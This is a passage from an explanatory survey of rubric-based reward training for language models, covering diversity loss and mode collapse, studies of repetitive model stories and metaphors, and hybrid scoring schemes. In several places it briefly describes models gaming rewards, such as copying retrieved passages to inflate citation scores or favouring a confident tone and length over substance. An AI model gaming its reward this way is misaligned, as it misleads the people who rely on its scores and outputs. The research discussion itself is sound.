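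Very different answers can meet the same criteria, so sharing criteria doesn't necessarily make outputs more alike. For example, a comic monologue and a quiet story about a ferry that never leaves the dock can both satisfy a rubric that asks for a quarrel between two brothers and an ending that follows from it. Whether variety falls depends on how the scores of different good answers compare, and on how training treats answers with equal scores.

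### Measuring variety

Researchers measure variety within a model by giving it the same prompt many times and comparing its answers, and variety across models by comparing one model's answers with another's. Variety within a model can increase while variety across models decreases. Suppose one model sets every story in a lighthouse and another sets every story on a ferry. If each model instead set half its stories in each place, each would be more varied, but the two would no longer differ in their choice of settings.

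Wording and meaning need separate measures. For wording, researchers count distinct words and phrases, or calculate the share of words two texts have in common. For meaning, they usually run each text through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts are unrelated.

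A person or a language model can also label the main idea of each answer. The effective number of ideas is then

effective number = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

where each p is the share of answers that use a given idea. The sum in brackets is the chance that two randomly chosen answers share an idea. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, call this the collision probability. Ten equally common ideas give an effective number of 10. If four fifths of a model's metaphors for time are rivers and ten other images share the rest equally, the effective number is only 1.6. Another common formula, based on entropy, gives 2.6 for the same metaphors because it counts rare images more heavily, so figures from different studies are often not comparable.

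Outputs can become more alike in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied, so checking only for repeated phrases can be misleading. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer publishes the training data and intermediate versions. On story prompts, a measure of distinct phrases rose from 0.23 in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while the average distance in meaning between two stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

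### What theory predicts

Many training methods subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Training then tries to maximize

average reward − b × drift

where b is the strength of the penalty. Drift is the average, over the new model's answers, of ln(new probability ÷ original probability). At the best possible policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total, so the value of a little more probability must be the same everywhere:

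reward − b × (ln(new probability ÷ original probability) + 1) = the same constant for every answer

Rearranging this gives

new probability ∝ original probability × exp(reward ÷ b)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full proof. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it to control theory and statistical physics, where it is the Boltzmann distribution.

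Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another shows what happens to their odds:

new odds = original odds × exp(difference in reward ÷ b)

Suppose the original model writes comic and quiet ferry stories equally often. If both kinds meet the same number of criteria, the odds stay even. If the rubric has ten equally weighted criteria and the comic stories meet two fewer, they score 0.2 lower. With b = 0.1, the odds of a comic story then fall by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, which gives about 88 quiet stories for every 12 comic ones. With a penalty ten times as strong (b = 1), the split would be about 55 to 45. With b = 0.02, only about one story in 22,000 would be comic.

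A list of yes-or-no criteria can therefore preserve more variety than an overall score, because it produces more ties. In a version of the example that adds the story told in dock notices, the original model writes all three kinds equally often. The rubric gives the comic and quiet stories 0.8 each and the notices 0.6, because the notices contain no dialogue. With b = 0.1, the shares become 47%, 47% and 6%, for an effective number of 2.3. A judge who consistently prefers quiet prose might give overall scores of 0.8 to the quiet story, 0.7 to the comic one and 0.6 to the notices. The shares then become 67%, 24% and 9%, for an effective number of 2.0.

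Other scores would reverse this result. A judge who gave all three stories 8 out of 10 would leave them equally common, while the rubric would still nearly eliminate the dock notices. A rubric preserves variety only among answers it scores equally. Many systems also use the judge's probability of "yes" as a continuous score, which removes most exact ties.

### Why ties may not last

The prediction about ties depends on the KL penalty, which many training runs don't use. The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3 both left it out. Without the penalty, any policy that always gets the top score is optimal. If a thousand stories tie for the top score, a policy that writes the same one every time is as good as one that writes all of them. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, an early paper on the problem, identifies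 this as a flaw in the standard objective and calls the result distribution collapse.

Chance then determines which of the tied answers the model keeps producing. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a problem, of which eight are correct by one route, four by another, and four are wrong. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization, every correct answer gets the same advantage, +0.58. But training reinforces the first route eight times and the second only four. The first is therefore likely to be even more common in the next group, and a route that stops appearing gets no reinforcement.

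d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested this on problems with many correct solutions, such as coloring a graph or writing a short program. Every correct solution earned the same reward. They measured the chance that two correct answers differed, which does not rise just because a model becomes more accurate. After training with three different methods in five domains, a 3-billion-parameter model had become less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. On the programming problems, it had originally solved 73 of 128 in more than one way, and after one of the methods as few as 22.

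The same study shows that the loss is avoidable even with equal rewards. The researchers stored one example of each correct solution the model found and trained the model equally on all of them. This raised both accuracy and variety. Unlike stories, these problems have checkable answers, but two ferry stories with the same rubric score earn equal rewards, just as two correct colorings do.

Adding a penalty does not fully solve the problem either. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to narrow, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues found in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2025) that weak penalties and equal rewards both tend to make even the theoretical target concentrated. The odds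 formula shows how equal rewards can do this, because tied outputs keep their original odds, even if those were uneven. If the original model sets 19 of every 20 stories in a lighthouse, a rubric that scores all settings equally will preserve that ratio.

A real model may also be unable to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this case for yes-or-no rewards. Suppose the model can either write many kinds of story and sometimes fail, or write one kind and almost never fail. With a weak penalty, even a small gain in the success rate outweighs a large loss of variety, so training favors writing one kind of story.

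### RISE-RL and ordinary rubric training

The theory gives reasons to expect either outcome, so the question needs evidence from models trained on rubrics. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RISE-RL*, trained models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on RubricHub, with no penalty for drifting. Their method adds an early step to ordinary rubric training. It finds up to five important criteria that the model's answers keep missing and adds them to the prompt as hints. It keeps the hinted answers that score above the average for unhinted ones, and trains the model to write such answers without the hints. The hints stop once they bring little further gain.

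To measure variety, Hou and colleagues had each model answer 32 creative writing prompts six times. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro then compared one model's six answers with another's and rated which set was more diverse and by how much, from slightly (1 point) to substantially (3 points). The researchers converted the average ratings to a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means a tie. RISE-RL's score was 5.8% higher than the untrained model's.

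This is a small gain. If the untrained model scored 0.50, RISE-RL scored about 0.53, an average lead of less than a fifth of a point. The judge was also instructed to look at sentence style, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery, and not to expect different plots or themes. So the result concerns how the stories were told, and provides almost no evidence about whether the model produced more ideas.

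In one of the paper's examples, four versions of the 14-billion-parameter model each wrote a scene about a Roman gladiator and his favorite weapon. All four narrators connect the weapon with a father or a brother. The untrained model and the RISE-RL model also chose the same title, "The Weight of the Gladius". Rubric training can't have created the family connection, since the untrained model already used it, but it didn't remove it either.

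The gain comes from RISE-RL, so it doesn't show what ordinary rubric training does. Hou and colleagues chart the diversity of the ordinary version but give no figure for it. They report that its coherence and style fell below the untrained model's. Across all the creative prompts, the judge's rating for "unsurprising or uncreative" writing improved slightly, from 9.19 to 8.84 (lower is better), while the rating for purple prose worsened from 7.82 to 8.84. By this judge's ratings, ordinary rubric training did not make individual stories more predictable, but the stories could still have become more like one another.

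Hou and colleagues also tracked entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more possible next words. According to their project page, entropy grew slowly during ordinary rubric training. With RISE-RL, it rose from 0.9 to 3.5 on writing prompts while the hints were in use, then settled at about 1.5, still above the ordinary version. These results count against the claim that rubric training without a penalty always causes a rapid collapse, since a collapse would have lowered entropy. But they are weak evidence about the variety of ideas, because entropy rises whether the probability is split between two plots or just between "gleamed" and "shone".

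*Rubric Curriculum RL* reports worse results for its comparison methods, which stopped improving or collapsed within a few hundred steps. Its own method kept entropy up and was still improving after 1,000 steps. That method compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately, and it changes the criteria as training proceeds. Changing criteria give the model less chance to settle on one kind of answer, which would support the claim that a fixed target causes narrowing. But the method makes both changes at once, so the comparison can't show which one preserved the entropy.

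### Repetitive stories, poems and metaphors

Models that the public uses repeat themselves far more than someone reading one answer at a time is likely to notice. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 5,000 stories from each of four small models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using five prompts as bare as "Write a story". Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of them, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of contemporary novels.

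Nearly all the repeated words appeared in every model's output, so the outputs were alike across models as well as within each one. The bare prompts probably exaggerate this similarity, because they give a model nothing to work from except its defaults. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behavior with more complex prompts but did not analyze it in this study.

Poems show a more mixed pattern. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026) collected 1.1 million poems from 16 models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used "light" in more than 40% of its poems. Other words were common in only one family of models. The Gemma models used "plea" in 26 to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. All the models also had a large vocabulary they rarely used. The most frequent 1% of words made up 46 to 62% of word use, compared with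 25% in a much smaller collection of published poems.

The best-known claim that different models give similar answers comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). It gave 25 models the prompt "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times each and reported two main clusters of answers, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models and found one dominant image and many rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers and weavers in 13.6%. The original researchers also shared answers from 43 models, in which rivers appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%.

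That is still very concentrated, but time was also an unusually favorable example. Of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried, it produced the least variety within each model. They also objected to how *Artificial Hivemind* judged similarity. It counted a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using answers to unrelated prompts, which typically score about 0.11, as the baseline. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format, so they score higher even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas scored above 0.8.

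Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as that, so some convergence remains. Neither study collected answers from people, and many people would presumably also compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish the hivemind, but they don't claim that it is false. They also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety, which suggests that the models can still produce other ideas.

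### Where in training variety falls

All this repetition could have causes other than rubrics. Hamilton described the narrowness of models' stories in 2024, before rubrics became a common training reward. The main other candidates are the text that models first learn from and their later training on sample answers and human preferences.

Karouzos and colleagues could separate these stages because Olmo 3's developer released a version of the model after each one. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions were trained first to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much the variety of meaning changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

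| Version | Imitation | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came before reinforcement learning. The Think version lost the most during imitation, when all its sample answers came from two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model, and training on answers from more sources restored a median of 40% of the lost variety. The choice of sample answers seems to matter at least as much as the training method.

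On story prompts, the effective number of distinct stories among 16 attempts fell from 6.9 to about 2.6 in both versions. The stories also got much better, and a model judge preferred them to the base model's stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety on these prompts, but its stories were no better than the base model's. Its training did not reward creative writing, so its results don't show what happens when reinforcement learning rewards good stories, with or without a rubric.

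Hamilton and Mimno looked for the name Elias in Olmo 3's training data. It appeared between 2 and 4 times per million words in the web text, about 53 times per million in the stories used for later training, and 2,428 times per million in the four models' output, so the models evidently did not just copy the frequencies in their data. Only 3.0% of the stories used for imitation contained any of the 11 words, compared with 8.0% of the preferred stories in the preference data and 10.9% of the stories in the reinforcement learning data. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult material, which are common in the other stories, and so toward harmless stories about lighthouses, but they did not test this.

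Preference training can also narrow a model because people like what is familiar. Skobelev and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which annotators tended to favor answers that the base model already found more likely, even when the answers were equally correct. The formula for the best policy shows why this matters. Suppose the reward includes a bonus for familiarity equal to a × ln(original probability). Then

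new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + a/b)

If a equals b, the exponent is 2, and an image that was three times as common as another becomes nine times as common. A perfectly accurate model of people's preferences would have the same effect. A rubric doesn't amplify common answers this way unless its criteria favor familiar answers or the judge more readily recognizes familiar answers as meeting them. In this respect, replacing overall preferences with a rubric could preserve variety.

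The evidence therefore favors imitation and preference training as the source of most of the sameness in current models, although the stage-by-stage results come from one model family. Rubrics could still contribute, because they can also affect what a model imitates. In *Writer-R1*, for example, a single larger model wrote five answers, and the model being trained learned from the one with the highest rubric score. If answers from two models gave Olmo 3 too little variety, answers from one could be worse.

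### An experiment that would isolate the rubric

To isolate the rubric's effect, researchers would need to change only the form of scoring. They could train three copies of one model on the same story prompts, with the same judge. For the first copy, the judge would score each answer criterion by criterion and add up the verdicts. For the second, it would read the same list but give a single score. For the third, it would give a single score without a list. Comparing the first two copies would show the effect of adding up separate verdicts, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the list.

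Gunjal and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* already made similar comparisons of scores in medicine. Measuring variety would require a few more precautions. Each scoring method needs several training runs, because chance can decide which of two tied styles takes over. The drift penalty must be equally strong for each method, and it would be worth repeating the experiment without one. A reward that improves the model faster may also reduce the variety of its outputs faster, so the researchers should compare copies that have drifted equally far from the original model, or that skilled readers find equally good.

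Each copy could then write 50 stories for each of several new prompts, and people who don't know which copy wrote each story could label its central idea. The researchers should count ideas only among the good stories, because training that removes bad stories also removes variety that nobody wants. On tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the fall in variety on one instruction-following test remained when they counted only correct answers, but only 38% remained on one programming test. Having fifty people write for the same prompts would show how much variety to expect.

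Testing whether shared rubrics make different models more alike would require two different starting models. In one condition, both would train on the same rubrics. In the other, each would train on rubrics written by a different author for the same prompts. If sharing rubrics makes models more alike, the two should end up more similar in the first condition. If they converge equally in both, the cause is more likely to be the judge, the prompts or something the models had in common before training.

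## Scoring that combines criteria with an overall judgment

Hybrid scoring combines a list of criteria, which makes known faults hard to overlook, with an overall judgment, which lets graders credit merits that nobody listed. Its forms differ in where graders apply the overall judgment and what it can override.

| Form | Where judgment enters | What it can override |
|---|---|---|
| A judge reads the list and gives one score | In balancing the criteria | The weights, and the list itself if the instructions allow it |
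| Criteria set a minimum and a judge ranks the answers that pass | In the ranking | Everything except the minimum |
| A model revises the criteria during training | In writing new criteria | Omissions, but usually not the original criteria |
| A formula adds a separate overall score to the rubric score | In the separate score | The rubric score, if the overall score has enough weight |

### Reading the list and giving one score

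The smallest change to ordinary rubric scoring is to give the judge the whole list of criteria and ask for a single score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* follows Gunjal and colleagues in calling this "implicit aggregation" because the judge combines the criteria without a stated formula.

In the bookshop example, answer A presents a full business case and meets all eight criteria, while answer B tells the owners to settle the lease on their largest branch first and meets three. A judge giving one score could give postage costs little weight when the chain may lose its stockroom. Whether it could also credit B for raising the lease depends on its instructions. Gunjal and colleagues told their judge to rate how well an answer satisfied the rubric, and a judge that took this literally would ignore the lease. In the medical experiments, scoring this way did better than a weighted sum but recovered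 only part of the lost appropriateness.

### Criteria as a minimum

Developers can also use criteria to reject unacceptable answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones and scores each from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. A high score on the additional criteria therefore can't make up for failing the essential ones. But the weighted sum still determines the ranking of the answers that pass.

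*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) instructs a judge to compare two answers. The judge first picks the most important objective criterion, such as a word limit or a required section, as a "gatekeeper" and checks both answers against it. The gatekeeper can't be a subjective rule such as "be creative". The judge then considers every other criterion in turn and decides which answer is better using its judgment, not a formula.

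A minimum works well when every acceptable answer must meet it. If someone asks for a 600-word speech, a 3,000-word speech is unsuitable however charming it is. But if the bookshop rubric had listed "estimates the cost of setting up" as essential, Answer B would have scored 0 instead of 0.375, and no later judgment could have raised its score. Whoever writes the rubric still has to know in advance what an excellent answer can leave out.

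### Criteria written after comparing answers

Some training methods add criteria to the list as answers come in. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, have a model compare eight pairs of answers to each request at every training step. One answer in each pair comes from the model in training and the other from an earlier version of it. The comparing model lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, turns them into weighted criteria and merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria. A judge then scores the answers on the old and new criteria together, so even the first answer to show an unlisted merit can earn credit for it.

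One of their examples also shows how this can go wrong. The request asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that this reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which Rezaei and colleagues present as a desirable quality the rubric would overlook. The claim is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. If the model comparing the answers failed to catch the error, it would write a criterion rewarding the false claim, and training would make that claim more common.

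AlpacaEval is a test in which a judge compares a model's answers with another model's. The model's win rate on it rose from 46.4% with fixed human-written rubrics to as much as 55.0% with new criteria. Rezaei and colleagues also prove that the error a rubric introduces into each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that true quality is a weighted sum over some complete list of criteria. Sadler rejected that assumption, and if merits interact, adding criteria may not close the gap between the rubric's score and true quality.

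The original criteria stay on the list, so A keeps its five-criterion lead in the bookshop example. If all the weights are equal, B can overtake A only by meeting at least six more of the new criteria than A does. The comparing model would have to split the point about the lease into six distinct criteria or give it a much larger weight.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, use a similar method to train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, another model runs a search on each question and writes criteria from what it finds. These criteria remain in use during training, when the same model reads all the answers to a question and adds two kinds of new criteria. Some reward strengths that the existing criteria miss, and others penalize tricks such as copying retrieved passages word for word to improve the citation score. Training without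 the new criteria lowered the average result by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training went on.

To keep the list short, Shao and colleagues remove new criteria on which all the answers score the same, then keep those with the largest standard deviation. When the list is full, a criterion describing one answer's unusual strength is therefore among the first they drop. A yes-or-no criterion has a standard deviation of 0.50 if four of eight answers meet it, but 0.33 if only one does.

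*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, because it keeps no fixed list of subjective criteria. For each pair of answers, the judge notes how they differ and then uses a general guide to write weighted criteria suited to those differences. It compares the answers on each criterion, using a scale from −2 to 2, and a formula outside the judge averages the results. Separate checks cover requirements such as length and format, and failing one can disqualify an answer.

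A judge comparing the two bookshop answers this way might write three criteria: whether the answer deals with what the decision depends on (weight 5), whether figures support it (weight 3), and whether the owners could act on it now (weight 2). If B scores +2, −2 and +1 on these, it wins with a weighted average of +0.6, even though nobody foresaw the lease.

Seeing the answers before writing the criteria raised scores on RewardBench v2, which tests whether a judge ranks better answers above worse ones. The full method scored 90.7. The score fell to 86.2 when the criteria were written from the request alone, and to 88.9 when the judge saw both answers but skipped the separate step of noting their differences.

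The judge may form a preference first and then write criteria to justify it, as some markers of school compositions decided the total before dividing it among the categories. The criteria would then look like reasons without having influenced the choice. Higher accuracy suggests that the criteria influence at least some choices, but it can't rule out after-the-fact justification for any particular pair.

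Jia and colleagues also trained a model with this reward. It averaged 71.3 on five tests, compared with 68.4 for a model trained with a conventional reward model. Nearly three quarters of the gain came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model grades writing. The score on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, fell by a point. None of the five tests directly measures whether the trained model writes better.

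Some methods use comparisons only to change the criteria's weights. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares every pair of answers on each criterion, then gives more weight to criteria that separate the current answers and less to those that overlap. This raised the average score on four tests from 60.2 with the original weights to 63.0. But the list of criteria doesn't change, so a merit that no criterion mentions still earns no credit.

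### Adding an independent overall score

The most direct attempt to keep what a list misses is to score the answer twice. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, have GPT-5 write a rubric from each request. A judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met, and the usual weighted sum gives a rubric score between 0 and 1. In a separate step, the same judge model rates the whole answer from 0 to 10 without seeing the rubric, and dividing by 10 puts this overall score on the same scale. The reward is

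reward = (rubric score + a × overall score) ÷ (1 + a)

where a sets how much the overall score counts. If the request contains rules that a program can check, such as a word limit, the share of checks passed enters the formula as a third score:

reward = (rubric score + check score + a × overall score) ÷ (2 + a)

The table compares the rubric and overall scores, without the program checks. The first two rows use a = 1, and the last two give a 7-billion-parameter model's results after training.

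| Test | Rubric only | Overall score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench v2, stronger judge | 77.0 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| RewardBench v2, weaker judge | 72.2 | 66.3 | 76.5 |
| WritingBench, after training | 57.9 | 53.2 | 58.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions), after training | 64.7 | 64.6 | 65.7 |

The rubric helped the weaker judge more than the stronger one. With the stronger judge, the overall score alone was better than the rubric alone. This fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that the smallest judges gain most from a rubric, and suggests that the case for using overall judgment gets stronger as judges become more capable.

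Combining the scores helped both judges, but this doesn't prove that the overall score captured unlisted qualities. Two imperfect scores with different errors usually rank answers better together than either does alone, as with Dawes's sums of weak indicators. A second score also breaks ties, which are common when criteria allow only three verdicts. Weng and colleagues could have tested for these effects by averaging two overall scores from the same judge. If that had raised 80.0 to nearly 84.7, the rubric would have added little more than a second overall score does.

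Another of their experiments gives better evidence that an overall score makes up for a poor rubric. They replaced GPT-5 with an open model that wrote somewhat worse rubrics. Performance on RewardBench v2 fell by 2.0 points when they used the rubric alone, but by only 0.6 when they used all three scores.

The gain in training was much smaller. Adding the overall score raised the WritingBench result by half a point, about one standard deviation between runs (0.4 to 0.5). The model began at 50.4, so the rubric alone produced nearly all of the improvement. WritingBench also grades by listed criteria, so it is poorly suited to measuring what an overall score adds. A conventional reward model, trained on people's preferences, did slightly better on this test (58.7) but worse on following instructions.

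The overall score also had little influence over most of the training run. Its weight started at 1 and fell steadily to 0 over 800 steps:

a = 1 − step ÷ 800

Without program checks, the overall score therefore makes up half of the reward at the start, a third at the midpoint and nothing at the end. Its share averages about 31% over the run. Weng and colleagues reasoned that early answers differ widely in general quality, while later ones are similar enough that only the criteria can distinguish them. They did not compare this schedule with a constant weight.

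They also ran a small human evaluation, in which three colleagues without expert training compared the model's answers to 150 requests before and after it was trained with all three scores. The majority preferred the trained model on 50.7% of requests and the untrained one on 8.7%, and called the rest ties. This supports the training as a whole but doesn't show what the overall score contributed, because nobody compared the trained model with one trained on the rubric alone.

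### How much weight the overall score needs

The bookshop answers show why adding an overall score may not change the result. Suppose the overall judge understands the importance of the lease and gives B 0.95 and A 0.6. With a = 1, A's reward is 0.80 and B's is 0.66, so A still wins. B wins only if

a > (rubric score of A − rubric score of B) ÷ (overall score of B − overall score of A)

In this case a must exceed 0.625 ÷ 0.35, or about 1.79. The same condition applies to any two answers when the overall judge prefers the one with the lower rubric score. With equal weights, that answer's lead in the overall score must exceed its deficit on the rubric. A judge that rarely gives very high or very low scores will seldom produce such a lead.

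Training can favor B even if B doesn't have the highest score, because an answer only needs to score above its group's mean. Suppose C and D, the two ordinary business cases with rubric scores of 0.75, also get overall scores of 0.6. Under the rubric alone, B's advantage was −1.54. With a = 1, it improves to −0.72, which is still the lowest in the group. B scores higher than C and D once a exceeds 1.07, and its advantage becomes positive once a exceeds 1.31.

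Weng and colleagues' weight never exceeds 1, so their formula would discourage B throughout training. After step 300, when a falls below 0.625, B could not beat A even if the judge gave B full marks and A none. The schedule also removes the overall score late in training, when narrow criteria do the most harm to unusual answers.

Raising the weight also increases the effect of the overall judge's biases. Suppose the judge scores an answer 0.1 higher whenever it sounds confident. With a = 1, sounding confident adds 0.050 to the reward and meeting one of the eight bookshop criteria adds 0.063. With a = 2, which is enough for B to win, sounding confident adds 0.067 and meeting a criterion adds only 0.042, so the model would gain more from a confident tone than from estimating demand.

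A developer could instead convert each score to an advantage within the group before adding them, which puts both on the same scale. Without this step, the rubric scores have more influence even at equal weight, because they are more spread out than the overall scores in this group. After conversion, B gets −1.54 from the rubric and +1.73 from the overall score, for a total of +0.19. A's total is +0.68, so A still wins, but training would no longer discourage B.

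The same conversion would magnify trivial differences whenever a judge gives four answers nearly identical scores. Weng and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and multiply the difference by 6, without dividing by the standard deviation.

### Grant reviewers who give both kinds of score

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, gives overall judgment much more power than these formulas do. Before a panel meets, the assigned reviewers score each application on several criteria, from 1 (best) to 9, and also give it an overall impact score. NIH's *Scoring System and Procedure* tells them that the impact score should reflect their overall evaluation rather than an average of the criterion scores. According to NIH's *EPR Fall2010 Update* (2010), reviewers use no set formula to get from the criterion scores to the impact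 score. The panel does not specifically discuss the criterion scores, but reviewers should update theirs if they change their minds.

A reviewer can therefore give an excellent impact score to a proposal with mediocre criterion scores. In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analyzed more than 123,700 applications for NIH's main research grant from 2010 to 2013. The score for approach, meaning the proposed methods, was the best predictor of the impact score, followed by the score for significance. Innovation, also one of the five criteria, was not a main predictor. Reviewers were free to let an original idea outweigh everything else, but they seem mostly to have rewarded sound methods.

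*Evaluation of the National Cancer Institute (NCI) Pathway to Independence Award* found a similar pattern in grants for early-career researchers. The research plan's score correlated at .78 with the overall score, compared with .49 for the research environment's score. The difference may partly arise because reviewers gave nearly every applicant good marks for environment, so those marks varied too little to predict much of the overall score.

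These correlations show which criteria reviewers' overall judgments follow, but not whether those judgments add anything of value. A correlation of .78 means the research plan's score accounts for about 61% of the variation in overall scores. The rest could come from the other criteria, discussion in the panel, a merit that no criterion covers, or chance. Separating these would require a measure of how good the research turned out to be.

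NIH's *Reviewer Guide* now groups the criteria into factors and calls the first, the importance of the research, the primary driver of the overall score. Patterson (2025), in *NIH Simplified Review Framework*, a talk for applicants at Florida State University, advises that the overall score can't be better than the score for importance. This is a university administrator's advice and not NIH policy, but if reviewers follow it, good methods can't make up for a poor importance score.

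A ceiling like this might help with the bookshop answers. If no answer could score higher overall than it scored on "deals with what the decision depends on", A's estimates could not make up for ignoring the lease. The rubric's author would not have to foresee the lease, although the judge would still have to notice it.

### Delaying the overall judgment

NIH reviewers can form an overall opinion at any point, and an early opinion can influence how they score the parts. *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) proposes a fixed order, called the Mediating Assessments Protocol, to prevent this in decisions such as whether to buy another company. Decision-makers first agree on the factors to assess. They then assess each factor separately, based on the facts, and judge the whole only after finishing all the assessments.

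Kahneman and colleagues base the protocol on hiring research and intend it to reduce both systematic biases and random errors. In an interview published by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that one essential purpose was "to delay intuition". The protocol delays the overall judgment but doesn't replace it with a sum of the assessments, so someone can still decide at the end that one bad assessment outweighs five good ones.

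The lecturers Bloxham and colleagues recorded mostly started with a mark for the whole work. Sadler would see this as natural, because an expert needs a view of the whole to know how much each part matters. Kahneman and colleagues would expect a first impression to distort later assessments.

Both concerns are reasonable, and they apply to different kinds of work. A buyer can assess a company's profits, debts and legal disputes one at a time without missing much. A story's dialogue is much harder to assess before you know what the writer is trying to do with the story.

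The protocol also doesn't guarantee a good final judgment. Completing the assessments first gives a judge better information, but the judge can still make unjustified exceptions, as the hiring managers studied by Hoffman and colleagues did even though they had the test results.

### Measured bonuses and discretionary ones

In *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, the economists Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994) study how measurement and judgment affect each other when a firm uses both to set pay. They begin with the distortions that objective measures cause. At Sears, for example, mechanics earned more when customers authorized more repairs, and some misled customers into buying repairs they didn't need. A bonus based on a supervisor's judgment of the work can correct such distortions.

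The difficulty is that no court can verify the supervisor's judgment, so the firm could deny that the work was good and keep the money. Workers then stop trusting its promises, and it has to manage without discretionary bonuses from then on. The firm therefore pays only if

bonus ≤ (yearly profit if it keeps the promise − yearly profit if it breaks it) ÷ interest rate

Suppose the promised bonus is £10,000 and the interest rate is 20%. The firm earns £8,000 a year using both kinds of bonus and would earn £5,000 using the objective measure alone. Keeping its word is worth £3,000 ÷ 0.2, or £15,000, so the firm pays the bonus. If the objective measure improves, profits might rise to £8,500 with both and £7,000 with the measure alone. Keeping its word is then worth only £1,500 ÷ 0.2, or £7,500, which is less than the bonus, so workers no longer believe the promise. If no smaller bonus is worth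 offering, the firm earns £7,000 a year, less than the £8,000 it earned before the measure improved.

Better measurement can also support judgment when the objective measure is useful only in combination with it, though a measure good enough to use alone undermines judgment. Suppose the firm would lose money using the objective measure alone, so if it breaks its promise of a discretionary bonus, it has to end the arrangement and earn nothing. With both kinds of bonus it earns £1,500 a year, which makes keeping its word worth £7,500, too little for a £10,000 promise to be believable. If a somewhat better measure raises the yearly profit to £2,500 but would still lose money by itself, keeping the promise is worth £12,500 and the discretionary bonus becomes possible.

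The point about distortion applies directly to training, since an overall score can correct a rubric that rewards the wrong things. The point about trust mostly doesn't apply, because a training program always gives the reward it computes. A similar problem could still arise in a developer's budget, because as cheap automatic rubrics improve, the developer loses less by dismissing the skilled readers who check the results, even if using both would produce better answers.

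Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also consider firms in which supervisors decide afterward how much weight to give each objective measure. A judge that reads a list of criteria and gives one score has the same freedom to weight the criteria.

### Length, favoritism and anchoring

Any use of overall scores risks bringing back the biases that led developers to write lists of criteria. Rezaei and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval show this for length bias. The right-hand column gives the win rate adjusted for judges' preference for longer answers.

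| Reward during training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Overall score | 42.2% | 26.9% |
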